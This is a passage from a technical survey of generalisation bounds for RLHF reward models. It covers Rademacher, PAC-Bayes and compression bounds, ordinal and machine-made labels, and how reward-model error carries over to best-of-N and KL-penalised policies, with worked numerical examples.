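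The Rademacher version of the bound restricts the class to logistic regression on embeddings of norm at most 1, with weights of norm at most W. The proof assigns one random sign to each rater, and the complexity term is 2W/√J, where J is the number of raters. With W = 5, this is 1.0 nats for 100 raters and 0.1 for 10,000. Extra comparisons from the same rater don't reduce it, because the proof bounds the complexity of a rater's average loss by that of a single comparison. The class is also too simple for personalisation. If the model concatenates the user, prompt and response embeddings, a linear function adds the same amount for a given user whatever the responses are, so it cannot represent two users with different tastes.

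### Experiments with synthetic raters

If half of all raters prefer longer responses and half prefer shorter ones, no single reward function can have an expected loss below 0.693 on pairs that differ only in length. A model that takes the rater's identity as an input can bring the loss close to zero, but this requires a larger function class. Barreto and colleagues propose a reward-feature model, in which all users share a set of learned features and each user has separate weights on them. Adapting the model to a new user requires fitting only that user's weights, by ordinary logistic regression.

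The experiment used the 60,829 training pairs of the UltraFeedback dataset but replaced the labels with those of synthetic raters. Each rater likes or dislikes each of 13 features of the text, such as its length or its share of adverbs, and prefers the response with the higher total across these features. Raters like a feature with probability p, so they disagree most at p = 0.5. The tests used 500 new raters.

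Barreto and colleagues found that accuracy on new users rose as the number of raters went from 20 to 100. But they lengthened training in proportion, so each rater contributed about the same number of comparisons. The experiment does not test whether 100 raters are better than 20 for the same total number of comparisons. Error on the training raters' own preferences tended to rise with the number of raters, since each rater is a separate prediction problem.

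Disagreement hurt an ordinary reward model much more than a reward-feature model with 32 or more features, whose accuracy hardly changed with p. With 60 raters and p = 0.7, the 32-feature model predicted 54.8% of a new user's choices after one example from that user, 70.5% after 10 and 79.0% after 90. Fitting a new final layer for each user on top of the ordinary reward model did not help, which suggests that the features must be learned from data that identifies each rater.

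### Ties and "slightly better"

Raters can often say more than which response is better. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turn such answers into a number Z between 0 and 1. A tie is 0.5, for example, and "slightly better" might be 0.75. With m now the reward of the first response minus that of the second, the loss becomes

Z log(1 + exp(−m)) + (1 − Z) log(1 + exp(m)).

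The one condition is that the label Z, averaged over raters, equals the probability that a rater prefers the first response. Suppose 80% of people prefer it and the only options are "better" (Z = 1), "same" (Z = 0.5) and "worse" (Z = 0). Then 60% answering "better" and 40% answering "same" would satisfy the condition. The expected loss is then the same for every label format, because the loss is linear in Z.

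Under this condition, the Rademacher complexity of the losses is never higher with finer labels than with binary ones. The proof treats a binary label as a finer label with added noise. For example, if the finer label is Z = 0.75, the binary label is 1 with probability 0.75, so its average is Z. For fixed random signs, the largest signed sum of losses in the class is a convex function of the labels, because it is a maximum of linear functions. By Jensen's inequality, replacing the noisy labels with their averages therefore cannot raise its expected value.

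The earlier class of two reward models, one favouring longer responses and the other favouring shorter ones, shows the size of the effect. Suppose in every pair, 75% of raters prefer the longer response. With 100,000 pairs, the complexity of the losses is 0.00126 for binary labels, 0.00089 if raters can also declare a tie, and 0.00063 if every label is exactly 0.75.

For larger classes, contraction limits the gain from finer labels. The slope of the loss in m is σ(m) − Z, whose absolute value is at most the larger of Z and 1 − Z. This limit is 0.5 for a tie and 1 for a binary label, so finer labels can at most halve the complexity part of the standard bound. In the running example with B = 5 and 100,000 comparisons, making half of the labels ties reduces that part from 0.063 to 0.050. The loss is unbounded in m, so the confidence part still needs bounded rewards or a tail condition.

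Liu and colleagues tested four label formats on a public preference dataset. They sampled the labels from "true" preference probabilities given by a 27-billion-parameter reward model, so their condition held by construction. The table shows the percentage of pairs that two smaller models ordered correctly in held-out data from the same dataset and in RewardBench, a separate benchmark.

| Labels | Llama 1B, same dataset | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, same dataset | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
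|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Binary | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |

The theorem applies to new pairs from the same source as the training data, where the differences are about as small as the variation between runs. The large gains are on RewardBench, which the theorem does not cover.

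A second experiment varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. With no ties, the Gemma model ordered 93.6% of held-out pairs correctly but had a loss of 6.48 nats, which requires some very large reward differences. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, the loss was 0.60 and accuracy was 94.7%. Ties probably help by limiting the size of the rewards. The loss on a tied pair grows without limit as m moves away from zero in either direction, so ties can stop the weights from growing indefinitely even if the other labels are perfectly consistent.

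Real raters may not satisfy the condition on averages. If 90% of people prefer a response but all of them call it "slightly better", training with Z = 0.75 moves the reward difference towards log 3 = 1.10, but the correct value is log 9 = 2.20. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. Raters would then have to estimate other people's preferences as well as report their own.

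### A separate margin for each comparison

Another way to measure the strength of a preference is to ask which of two preferences is stronger. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) uses the learned reward difference of the weaker preference as a margin that the reward difference of the stronger one should exceed. If γ_i is the margin and m_i the reward difference for pair i, the training loss on that pair is log(1 + exp(γ_i − m_i)).

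Their generalisation bound avoids the problem of the unbounded loss by using a ramp loss in the proof. The ramp loss is 1 if the pair is in the wrong order, falls in a straight line to 0 as the reward difference rises from 0 to γ_i, and stays at 0 after that. It always lies between 0 and 1, so McDiarmid's inequality applies. Its slope is at most 1/γ_i, and applying contraction to each comparison with its own slope gives the complexity term. Finally, the ramp loss is never more than the training loss divided by log 2, because the training loss is at least log 2 whenever m_i is below γ_i. The unbounded loss therefore enters only as an average over the training data, which is a known number. For linear rewards with features of norm at most R and weights of norm at most W, the share of new pairs in the wrong order is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

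(average training loss)/log 2 + (4RW/n) √(Σ_i 1/γ_i²) + √(2 log(2/δ)/n).

With RW = 5, 100,000 comparisons and every margin equal to 1, the last two terms are 0.063 and 0.009. The bound is then better than a coin flip only if the training loss is below 0.30. Keeping the ramp loss in the first term would make the bound much tighter. If 20% of training pairs fell short of their margins, the bound would be at most 0.27.

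Even a few small margins can sharply increase the complexity term. If 1% of the margins were 0.01 and the rest were 1, it would rise from 0.063 to 0.64. Chittepu and colleagues use this effect to interpret a comparison between two ways of choosing which preferences to compare. Random pairing gives more weight to strong preferences, while an iterative method represents all preferences equally and so includes more small margins. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained by a version of DPO, random pairing scored higher on RewardBench (78.9 vs 76.7) and had a higher win rate against ordinary DPO (62.4% vs 57.8%).

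On test pairs from UltraFeedback, the source of the training data, the result was reversed, with the iterative method ordering 80.0% of pairs correctly and random pairing 71.1%. This setting is the closest to the one the bound describes, so the results weakly support it. Chittepu and colleagues treat the theorem as intuition because their margins change during training and can be zero, and their examples reuse the same preferences. Replacing the strength labels with random ones slightly raised the iterative method's accuracy, so its advantage probably comes from the choice of pairs rather than the margins.

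### Labels from a model

Machine-made labels can increase the sample size with little effort. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a paper on simulated robot control, starts from 100 labelled pairs. It fits three reward models to these pairs, generates new pairs with a learned model of the environment, and labels them with the reward models. It keeps only the pairs for which the reward models' predictions are confident and agree closely.

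In the LEASE bound, the complexity and confidence terms shrink as the total number of pairs grows, but an added term, the share of wrong machine-made labels (η) times the largest possible loss, does not. In the running example with B = 5, the gap is 1.02 nats for 1,000 human comparisons. Adding 99,000 machine-labelled pairs reduces this to 0.10 but adds about 9.9η, so for the same training loss the extra pairs lower the bound only if η is below 9.3%. On three robot-hand tasks, LEASE's screening reduced η from 14.6% to 12.6%.

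Using the largest loss overstates the effect of wrong labels, because a wrong label changes the loss on a pair by exactly the size of the reward difference. But screening for confidence selects pairs with large differences, about 2.9 or more at the 95% threshold used for these tasks. An η of 12.6% therefore still shifts the average loss by at least 0.37 nats for the model that assigned the labels.

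The larger sample size is also hard to justify. The proof treats all pairs as independent draws from one distribution, but the new pairs come from the current policy in a learned simulator, and their labels come from a model fitted to the original 100 human labels. In practice, adding machine-made labels helped one reinforcement learning algorithm more than another. On six locomotion datasets, the first algorithm's average score was 59.4 with 100 human labels, 64.4 after adding machine-made ones and 64.5 with 2,000 human labels. The second algorithm's scores were 65.2, 66.4 and 77.9.

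### The same responses, judged differently

More raters increase the effective sample size, and finer labels or larger margins improve the constants in the bound, but none of these changes which responses people judge. Responses that the reference policy almost never produces stay almost absent from the data, however many raters label the pairs.

Barreto and colleagues tested their reward-feature model by using best-of-N to choose among up to 40 responses from two other, newer language models. Its choices beat the ordinary reward model's more often as N grew. This is encouraging for personalisation, but their bound doesn't predict it. LEASE adds pairs from the current policy, but it labels them with the reward model whose accuracy on those pairs is in doubt. Estimating η would require human judgements of the new pairs.

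## Bounds computed for real networks

A linear reward on fixed features has a generalisation gap of at most 0.10 nats with 100,000 comparisons, if rewards lie between −5 and 5. Engineers often train every layer of the language model as well, which adds billions of weights. The proof still holds for these larger models, but the standard upper bounds on their Rademacher complexity are far above 0.693 nats, the loss of a constant reward. A compression-based method gives informative bounds for a model with four billion parameters, in experiments where about a kilobyte could record the changes made by training.

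### Where the product of layer norms comes from

A deep network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W_1, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies the result by W_2, and so on. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Suppose that layer j has a spectral norm of at most s_j and that the nonlinear functions never increase distances or move zero. Changing W_i by a matrix of spectral norm ε then shifts the output for input x by at most

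ε × ‖x‖ × (product of s_j over all layers j other than i).

When a layer's weight matrix W_i changes slightly, the earlier layers can stretch the input before it reaches W_i, and the later layers can stretch the resulting error. The effect on the output can therefore grow with the product of the other layers' norms. Norm-based bounds approximate the class by a finite set of networks, and this product determines how closely spaced the set must be. The complexity is then proportional to the product of all the layer norms. With 32 layers of norm 2, the product is 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. Because the bound on the generalisation gap falls like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, offsetting this factor would take 2^64 times as many comparisons. If the norms were 1.1, the product would be about 21.

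The factor reflects the class of networks as well as the proof. If 31 layers each equal twice the identity matrix and the nonlinear function leaves positive numbers unchanged, together they multiply a positive input by 2^31. A final layer of norm 2 then gives a linear reward with weight norm 2^32. A uniform bound has to cover this reward because it is in the class, even if training would never produce it.

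Transformers rescale their hidden states between layers, so the states cannot grow in this way, but later layers can still amplify a small error from an early one. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, compare two earlier transformer bounds that contain a factor C^L, where L is the number of layers and C depends on the layer norms. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses bounds of this type, which depend on depth through the norms but not explicitly on the number of parameters.

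Measurements on trained networks suggest how large such products can become. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the weight norms of 145-million-parameter transformers during training. They combined the limits for each component into an upper bound on how much a change in the input could change the output. A model with a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model's accuracy, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264. That model operated far from this worst case, with a largest activation of 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, compared with 148,480 for the unconstrained model.

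Sakai and Imaizumi avoid the product by counting free parameters. A grid with spacing ε over p parameters has roughly (1/ε)^p points, and the bound depends on the logarithm of this number, p log(1/ε). Making the grid 4.3 billion times finer adds only 22 per parameter to this logarithm. For L layers of N × N matrices with rank at most r, their bound is of order √(rLN/n), up to constants and logarithmic factors.

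With N = 4,096, L = 32 and 100,000 comparisons, this expression is 73 for full-rank matrices and 4.6 for rank 16. It falls below 0.693 at about 1.1 billion comparisons for full rank and 4.4 million for rank 16. Sakai and Imaizumi computed the main factors of their bound for a family of small published language models. These factors grew more slowly with depth and width than those of an earlier bound, but the full bounds are "likely to be numerically vacuous". Their theorem covers a simplified transformer that lacks some standard components, such as residual connections.

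A bound that shrinks faster with the number of examples n would not necessarily be tighter for reward models. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) derives excess-loss bounds that fall like 1/n and extends them to unbounded and heavy-tailed inputs. But if the complexity is comparable to the number of parameters p, a bound of order p/n is smaller than one of order √(p/n) only when n exceeds p. Preference datasets have thousands of times fewer examples than the language models trained on them have parameters.

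### Training only the last layer

If engineers freeze the language model and train only a linear head, the norms of the frozen layers no longer affect the bound. In Sakai and Imaizumi's theorem, the final layer contributes a separate term of order (log n)^(3/2)/√n. With 100,000 comparisons, this term is 0.12 before constants, compared with 73 for the full-rank layers below it. The direct calculation for linear rewards, which includes all constants, gives the 0.10 nats above.

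This bound requires features that do not depend on the comparisons used to train the head. If engineers train the whole network until it memorises 100,000 labels decided by coin flips, one of its features might be 1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one. If they then freeze the network and train a new head on the same pairs, a weight of 5 on this feature gives a training loss of 0.000045. The linear bound would put the expected loss at no more than about 0.10, but no model can achieve an expected loss below 0.693 on new coin flips.

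Engineers can restore the guarantee by training the features on one half of the comparisons and the head on the other half, which raises the gap from 0.10 to 0.14. The guarantee also holds for pretrained features if the pretraining text did not include the comparisons, though this can be hard to verify for a public preference dataset.

### The dispute over uniform bounds

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, found that standard image classifiers could fit training images with random labels. A class that can fit every pattern of labels has the highest possible Rademacher complexity, so a uniform bound over the whole class is vacuous. One response was to consider only the networks that gradient descent finds. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed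 that this can also fail by constructing cases in which every network in the restricted class has a test error below ε, but a two-sided uniform bound on the gap between training and test error exceeds 1 − ε.

An example with preference data shows how this can happen. Suppose the preferred response always leads by 31.6 on one useful feature, and a billion other features differ by random amounts with mean 0 and variance 1. One step of gradient descent from zero gives weights proportional to the sum of the feature differences over the 100,000 training pairs. On a new pair, ignoring the common scale factor, the useful feature adds 100 million to the reward difference. The other features add random noise with a standard deviation of 10 million, so the model almost always ranks the pair correctly.

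If all the noise differences in the training set are reversed, the useful feature still adds 100 million on each pair, but the noise the model memorised now subtracts about a billion, so the model orders every pair wrongly. The reversed dataset was as likely as the original, so for almost any dataset, training could have produced a model that is accurate on new pairs and wrong on every pair in that dataset. A two-sided uniform bound has to allow for this gap of nearly 1 between the error on the dataset and the error on new pairs. Rademacher complexity limits the gap in both directions, so it is large here too.

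Despite these results, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that uniform bounds may work when gradient descent includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, which keeps the weights small. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that when a model has far more parameters than data, no bound, uniform or not, can be tight for every data distribution if it depends only on the training set and the learned model. Such a bound can still be tight for the distributions that occur in practice.

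*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that the success of very large models is less surprising than many theory papers suggest, and cites recent bounds that tighten as models grow. However, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* lists both negative and positive results and says it is unclear whether such explanations apply to practical networks.

### PAC-Bayes and compression

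The PAC-Bayes approach replaces the complexity of the whole class with a measure of how far training has moved from a starting point. The analyst chooses a probability distribution P over models, called the prior, before seeing the data. Training then produces another distribution, Q. *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning* (2025) states the classical result for reward models. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

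expected loss ≤ training loss + √((KL(Q ‖ P) + log(n/δ))/(2(n − 1))),

where both losses are averages over models drawn from Q. With 100,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the gap is 0.0085 if the divergence is zero and 0.071 if it is 1,000 nats. The number of parameters matters only through the divergence. For the preference loss with rewards between −5 and 5, the gap is ten times as large because the loss has a range of 10. The bound is therefore more useful for the share of pairs in the wrong order, which already lies between 0 and 1.

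Compression bounds apply the same idea to a single model. If a code fixed in advance can describe the model in C bits, the analyst gives it a prior probability of about 2^(−C), which corresponds to a divergence of C log 2 nats. For a billion weights at 16 bits each and 100,000 comparisons, the bound on the gap is 235, which is useless for a share between 0 and 1. To get a bound of 0.1, the description must be no longer than about 2,900 bits, or 360 bytes. If the pretrained model is fixed before the comparisons arrive, the code only has to describe the changes made in training on them.

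### A usable bound for a model with four billion parameters

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied a compression bound to policies. In this type of reinforcement learning, a program checks each answer, for example by running unit tests on generated code. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, an openly available model with about four billion parameters, and worked in three stages:

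1. They trained a "teacher" with ordinary reinforcement learning, using small trainable matrices added to the frozen model.
2. They trained a much more compact "student" to match the teacher's token probabilities on responses that the student wrote. The student had 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in total.
3. They rounded each of these numbers to one of five values and compressed the result to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits.

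The bound depends only on the final student, so the size of the teacher and the number of attempts in training do not matter.

Random sampling of responses adds a difficulty, because the distribution of responses depends on the model. The proof handles this by drawing random numbers in advance for every possible token at every position. The model adds them to its scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers have the right distribution, this gives exactly the usual sampling probabilities. The response is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model, so the compression argument applies.

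For m prompts with k sampled responses each, the student's accuracy on new prompts is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least its measured accuracy minus

(1 + 1/√k) × √((C log 2 + 2 log C + log(2/δ))/(2m)).

To save computation, the researchers measured accuracy on 4,096 randomly chosen prompts with 64 responses each. This sampling adds 2.2 percentage points to the gap. The table shows the gaps calculated from their formula and the published code lengths.

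| Domain | Training prompts | Student's size (bits) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

Zhu and colleagues report gaps of 6 to 11 points between the student's accuracy and the guaranteed accuracy, which was still 9 to 51 points above the base model's. On database queries, the base model was right only about 5% of the time under strict formatting rules, so part of the improvement there may come from learning the format.

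The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the compact model, without a teacher, lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15% on average. Even standard small adapters on the same base model were too large for any useful bound. It is unknown whether much larger models can tolerate this much compression.

The same method could be used for a reward model. With 100,000 comparisons and a 7,726-bit change to a pretrained model, the bound would limit the gap between training and new pairs to 16 points in the share ordered correctly. If the model ordered 75% of the training pairs correctly, it would be guaranteed to order at least 59% of new pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

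### Checked rewards and learned rewards

In these experiments, the reward in the bound is the quantity that the researchers want to guarantee. The checker can score any response, including the new ones that the trained policy writes, and the score has a known range. The bound therefore applies directly to the optimised policy. (It guarantees only that answers pass the checker, which may be less than what users want if the unit tests are weak.)

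If a learned reward replaced the checker, the theorem would still hold, but it would only guarantee a high learned reward on new prompts. A policy that produces responses the reward model overrates would easily satisfy this guarantee. A bound on human preferences would need human judgements of the policy's own responses.

*VeriBound* (2026) covers an intermediate case, in which a reward model learns from labels that formal verification tools assign to individual reasoning steps. Its PAC-Bayes bound depends on the accuracy of the tools and on how much the new task differs from the training task. In experiments on six benchmarks, the bounds were tight within a constant factor. Such bounds can still be vacuous because, for example, a factor of five turns a true error of 20% into a bound of 100%.

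### A PAC-Bayes bound for a variational reward model

A PAC-Bayes bound can be vacuous even if it comes from a model designed for preference data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, propose a reward model that first represents each prompt by random weights on several objectives, such as safety, and each response by random semantic features. The reward is a function of these weights and features. The bound limits the share of new pairs in the wrong order, and its penalty is

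√((D + log(1/δ) + 2.5 log n + 8)/(2n − 1)).

Here D is the divergence of the learned weights and features from their priors, summed over all n training pairs. If the average divergence per pair is d, then D = nd, and the penalty approaches √(d/2) instead of zero as n grows. This limit is below 0.1 only if d is below 0.02 nats, in which case the features can carry almost no information for distinguishing good responses from bad ones.

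This bound can never fall below 0.5, the error rate of a coin flip. The prior treats the two responses alike, so features drawn from it would give the wrong order (or a tie) at least half the time. Pinsker's inequality implies that moving to a distribution with divergence d from the prior changes the probability of any event by at most √(d/2). The training error is therefore at least 0.5 − √(d/2), and the penalty adds more than √(d/2). Jensen's inequality extends the argument to pairs with different divergences.

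Liu and colleagues argue that the bound is tighter than one for an ordinary reward model because training can reduce D. But the bound is always vacuous, so it cannot explain why their model might predict preferences better, and the case for the model has to rest on its experimental results.

### Following the training dynamics

Another way to avoid a large class is to calculate how gradient descent changes each reward difference. Im and Li (2024) do this for DPO in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*. They train only the network's last layer and consider single-token responses. How much each training pair then changes another pair's reward difference depends on whether the pairs share preferred or rejected tokens and on how similar their prompts' features are.

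The data consist of K concepts, such as personality traits. Each has one cluster of prompts that fit the concept and one of prompts that do not, with Q examples in each cluster. The analysis stops training early, when all the reward differences on training pairs are between 0.027 and 1.10. This avoids the unlimited growth of the weights that occurs when labels are perfectly consistent. Under further conditions, and with a probability that approaches 1 as Q grows, the share of new pairs in the wrong order is at most

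2KQ² exp(−Q^(1/4)/6).

The exponential dominates only for enormous datasets. With one concept, the expression first drops below 1 at about 5.6 billion examples per cluster. At 500 examples, the number in the dataset Im and Li use, the expression is about 227,000. They also give a tighter version. The theorem requires narrower clusters as Q increases. At 5.6 billion examples, the standard deviation in each coordinate could be at most 0.0000033, with the two cluster centres 2 apart.

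The theory's qualitative predictions fared better. Im and Li trained all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on between 1 and 16 personality traits. As the analysis predicts, reward differences grew more slowly when there were more traits, on both training and test statements. After the researchers removed a shared component, the features for different traits were also nearly orthogonal, as the theorem assumes. There is no corresponding guarantee for longer responses.

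### What a held-out test set gives

Engineers can get a tighter guarantee for a finished reward model by testing it on comparisons they did not use in training. For 10,000 independent pairs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of

± √(log(2/0.05)/(2 × 10,000)) = ± 0.0136.

If the model orders 7,500 of the pairs correctly, its accuracy on new pairs from the same source is between 73.6% and 76.4%. This interval does not depend on the number of weights or the training method. It is wider than necessary, as the usual normal approximation gives ± 0.8 points. For the preference loss with rewards between −5 and 5, Hoeffding's interval is ± 0.14 nats. If the loss is unbounded, a test set, like a training set, may miss rare pairs with enormous losses.

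Choosing among several models with the same test set widens the interval only slightly. For 100 models fixed before the test, the 2 inside the logarithm becomes 200, and the interval is ± 2.0 points for all of them at once. For a million models, it is ± 3.0 points.

In the study of checkable rewards, the gap would have been 2.4 points instead of 10.9 if the 4,096 prompts for measuring accuracy had come from a set not used in training. Many such prompts were available. Each of the two training stages ran for 200 steps with 64 prompts per step and so used at most 12,800 prompts, which means the final teacher and student never saw most of the 456,285 mathematics prompts. Zhu and colleagues also prove the simpler bound that applies to unused prompts, and use it to test students on domains other than the one they were trained for.

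A generalisation bound has advantages over a test set when fresh labels are scarce or do not yet exist. It lets engineers train on all the comparisons, and it covers every model in the class, including any they choose after looking at the training results. It can also help them decide how to collect more data, such as whether to hire new raters or buy more labels from existing ones. A test set can measure the effect of such choices only after they have made them.

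To measure accuracy on the optimised policy's responses, engineers need a new test set in which people compare those responses. The ± 1.4 points would then apply to that policy's responses, but further optimisation would change them again.

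## Carrying the bound to the optimised policy's responses

Every bound so far limits the average error on comparisons between responses sampled from the reference policy. The optimised policy π puts more probability on responses with a high learned reward r̂, including those that the reward model overrates, so the average error on π's responses may be large even when it is small on the reference policy's.

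Engineers can measure the learned gain, which is the average of r̂ over the optimised policy's responses minus its average over the reference policy's responses to the same prompts. They want to know the true gain, which is the same difference computed with the true reward r*. We again assume that raters follow a Bradley-Terry model, so that r* exists.

### The change-of-measure inequality

The error on one response is e(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y). If each optimised response y is paired with a reference response y' to the same prompt, the learned gain minus the true gain is the average of e(x, y) − e(x, y'). This difference cancels the unknown constant for each prompt and leaves the error in a reward difference, m̂ − m*.

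The next step replaces the average over π by an average over π_ref. Let ρ(y | x) = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) be the density ratio. Averaging a quantity over π gives the same result as multiplying it by ρ and averaging over π_ref, so

learned gain − true gain = E [ρ(y | x) (m̂ − m*)],

where the reference policy now draws both responses independently. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most

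C × Δ, with C = √(E ρ²) and Δ = √(E (m̂ − m*)²).

C is the coverage coefficient, and Δ is the root-mean-square error in reward differences on the kind of pairs that raters compared. If the two policies are identical, C is 1. If π produces only the rarest responses, which together have 1% probability under the reference policy, and keeps their original proportions, then ρ is 100 on those responses and 0 elsewhere, so C is 10.

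For a given Δ, the error in the gain is largest when the reward model's errors rise in proportion to the density ratio, so that it overrates exactly the responses that π has made more likely. This assumption is pessimistic for a policy chosen without using r̂, but less so for one that maximises r̂, because the responses it makes more likely include overrated ones.

### Best-of-N

For best-of-N, the coefficient has a closed form. Let u be the share of reference responses that have a lower learned reward than y. If there are no ties, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. A response of rank u wins if the other N − 1 draws all rank below it, so its density ratio is N u^(N−1), and

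C² = ∫ N² u^(2N−2) du = N²/(2N − 1).

For large N, C is about √(N/2). In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) derives the matching upper bound on the chi-squared divergence, C² − 1 ≤ (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), and the earlier upper bound of log N − (N − 1)/N on the KL divergence. The proof allows different responses to have the same reward, provided that the winning response depends on the draws only through their rewards.

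For linear rewards between −1 and 1 and 100,000 comparisons, the error bound is 0.75. At N = 14, where the divergence is only 1.7 nats, C is 2.69 and the error in the gain can be as large as 2.02. The learned gain cannot exceed 2 with these rewards, so the inequality cannot guarantee any true gain from N = 14 onwards. At N = 1,024, C is 22.6 and the bound on the error in the gain is 17.

Two refinements move this limit in opposite directions. First, best-of-14 cannot reach a learned gain of 2. Mroueh's bound on the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies can assign to any event, limits the gain to 1.52. With this stricter limit, the inequality above gives no guarantee at any N. Second, the inequality wastes some of the information in Δ. The error minus its average for the prompt has mean zero under π_ref, so ρ − 1 can replace ρ before the Cauchy-Schwarz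 step. The mean squared error in reward differences is also twice the variance of the error within a prompt. Together these facts give the centred bound

learned gain − true gain ≤ √((C² − 1)/2) × Δ,

which is 1.33 at N = 14. With both refinements, a guarantee is possible up to N = 20, or 2.0 nats, but only if the learned gain is close to its maximum.

The error bound behind the figure of 0.75 shrinks only like n^(−1/4) as the number of comparisons n grows. For best-of-1,024, even the uncentred inequality can guarantee a gain only if Δ falls below 0.088, which would take about 530 million comparisons. Doubling N requires four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

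Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare best-of-N with any other policy π* that an engineer might have wanted. For rewards between 0 and R_max, they bound its shortfall in true reward, up to constants, by

R_max × C*² × log(R_max/ε)/N + √N × ε,

where C* is the coverage coefficient of π* and ε is the root-mean-square error in rewards under the reference policy. The first term falls with N because more draws are more likely to include a response as good as those of π*. The second is the coverage coefficient of best-of-N times the error, as in the inequality above. If R_max = 1, C* = 4 and ε = 0.01, and we ignore constants and the logarithm, the sum is smallest near N = 217, at 0.22.

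A better proof could not remove the growth with √N. Huang and colleagues show that for every N above a constant, there are cases in which best-of-N falls short by at least √N × ε, up to logarithmic factors, even though π* has good coverage. They also prove that when C* is at least 4, any method that relies on the same reward model falls short by at least C* × ε/4 in the worst case. In the example this is only 0.01, so the result does not rule out methods with a much smaller worst-case shortfall than best-of-N.

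### Policies trained with a KL penalty

A limit on the KL divergence does not limit C. By Jensen's inequality, C is at least exp(KL/2), but it can be far larger. Suppose a policy copies the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise picks from a set of responses whose total probability under the reference policy is 10^(−12). Its KL divergence is only 0.22 nats, while C is 10,000. With rewards between −1 and 1, these responses can change the error in the gain by at most 0.04, so the Cauchy-Schwarz bound is much too large in this example.

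The policy that exactly maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence has a density ratio proportional to exp(r̂/β). If the learned rewards lie between −B and B, Kantorovich's inequality gives C ≤ cosh(B/β). With B = 1, this upper limit is 1.54 at β = 1 and about 11,000 at β = 0.1. In the example with Δ = 0.75, C × Δ can exceed 2 once β is below 0.61. The limit is for the worst case, in which a few responses score 1 and nearly all others score −1, so an engineer who can sample from both policies may find a much smaller C.

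### A guarantee in terms of correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a similar bound that starts from the correlation c between the learned and true rewards under the reference policy. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under that policy. The difference r̂ − c r* then has variance 1 − c², and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

true gain ≥ [learned gain − √((1 − c²)(C² − 1))]/c.

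Suppose c = 0.9 and the learned rewards are normally distributed. Best-of-14 raises the learned reward by 1.70 standard deviations on average, and the bound guarantees a true gain of 0.68. The guarantee falls to zero near N = 57.

If the two rewards are jointly normal, however, the true gain is exactly 0.9 times the learned gain at every N and keeps growing with N. The bound fails at large N because a correlation, like a mean squared error, does not determine how the error behaves on the highest-scoring responses.

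### When large errors are rare enough

A stronger assumption about the tails of the error gives a bound that grows much more slowly. Suppose that within each prompt the error, minus its mean, is sub-Gaussian with parameter s under the reference policy:

E_ref exp(λ(e − ē)) ≤ exp(λ²s²/2) for every λ.

The Donsker-Varadhan inequality states that for any function f, the average of f under π is at most KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref exp(f). Setting f = λ(e − ē) and dividing by λ gives

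E_π e − E_ref e ≤ KL/λ + λs²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 KL)/s, where it equals s √(2 KL). Averaging over prompts gives a bound of the same form, with the average KL divergence under the root. The true gain is therefore at least the learned gain minus s √(2 KL).

Mroueh applies the same inequality to the reward itself. If the learned reward has sub-Gaussian parameter σ under the reference policy, no algorithm can raise it by more than σ √(2 KL). He proposes that this explains the root-KL growth observed in experiments. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) proves a related upper bound on the true gain for a softened version of best-of-N. These bounds limit how much a policy can improve, but a guarantee needs a lower bound on the true gain, which requires a limit on the error.

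The table compares the bounds for best-of-N when Δ = 0.75 and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The sub-Gaussian column uses s = 0.53, the standard deviation of the error, which is the smallest value s could take.

| N | KL (nats) | C | C × Δ | Centred bound | Sub-Gaussian bound | Largest possible learned gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.51 | 1.13 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 14 | 1.71 | 2.69 | 2.02 | 1.33 | 0.98 | 1.52 |
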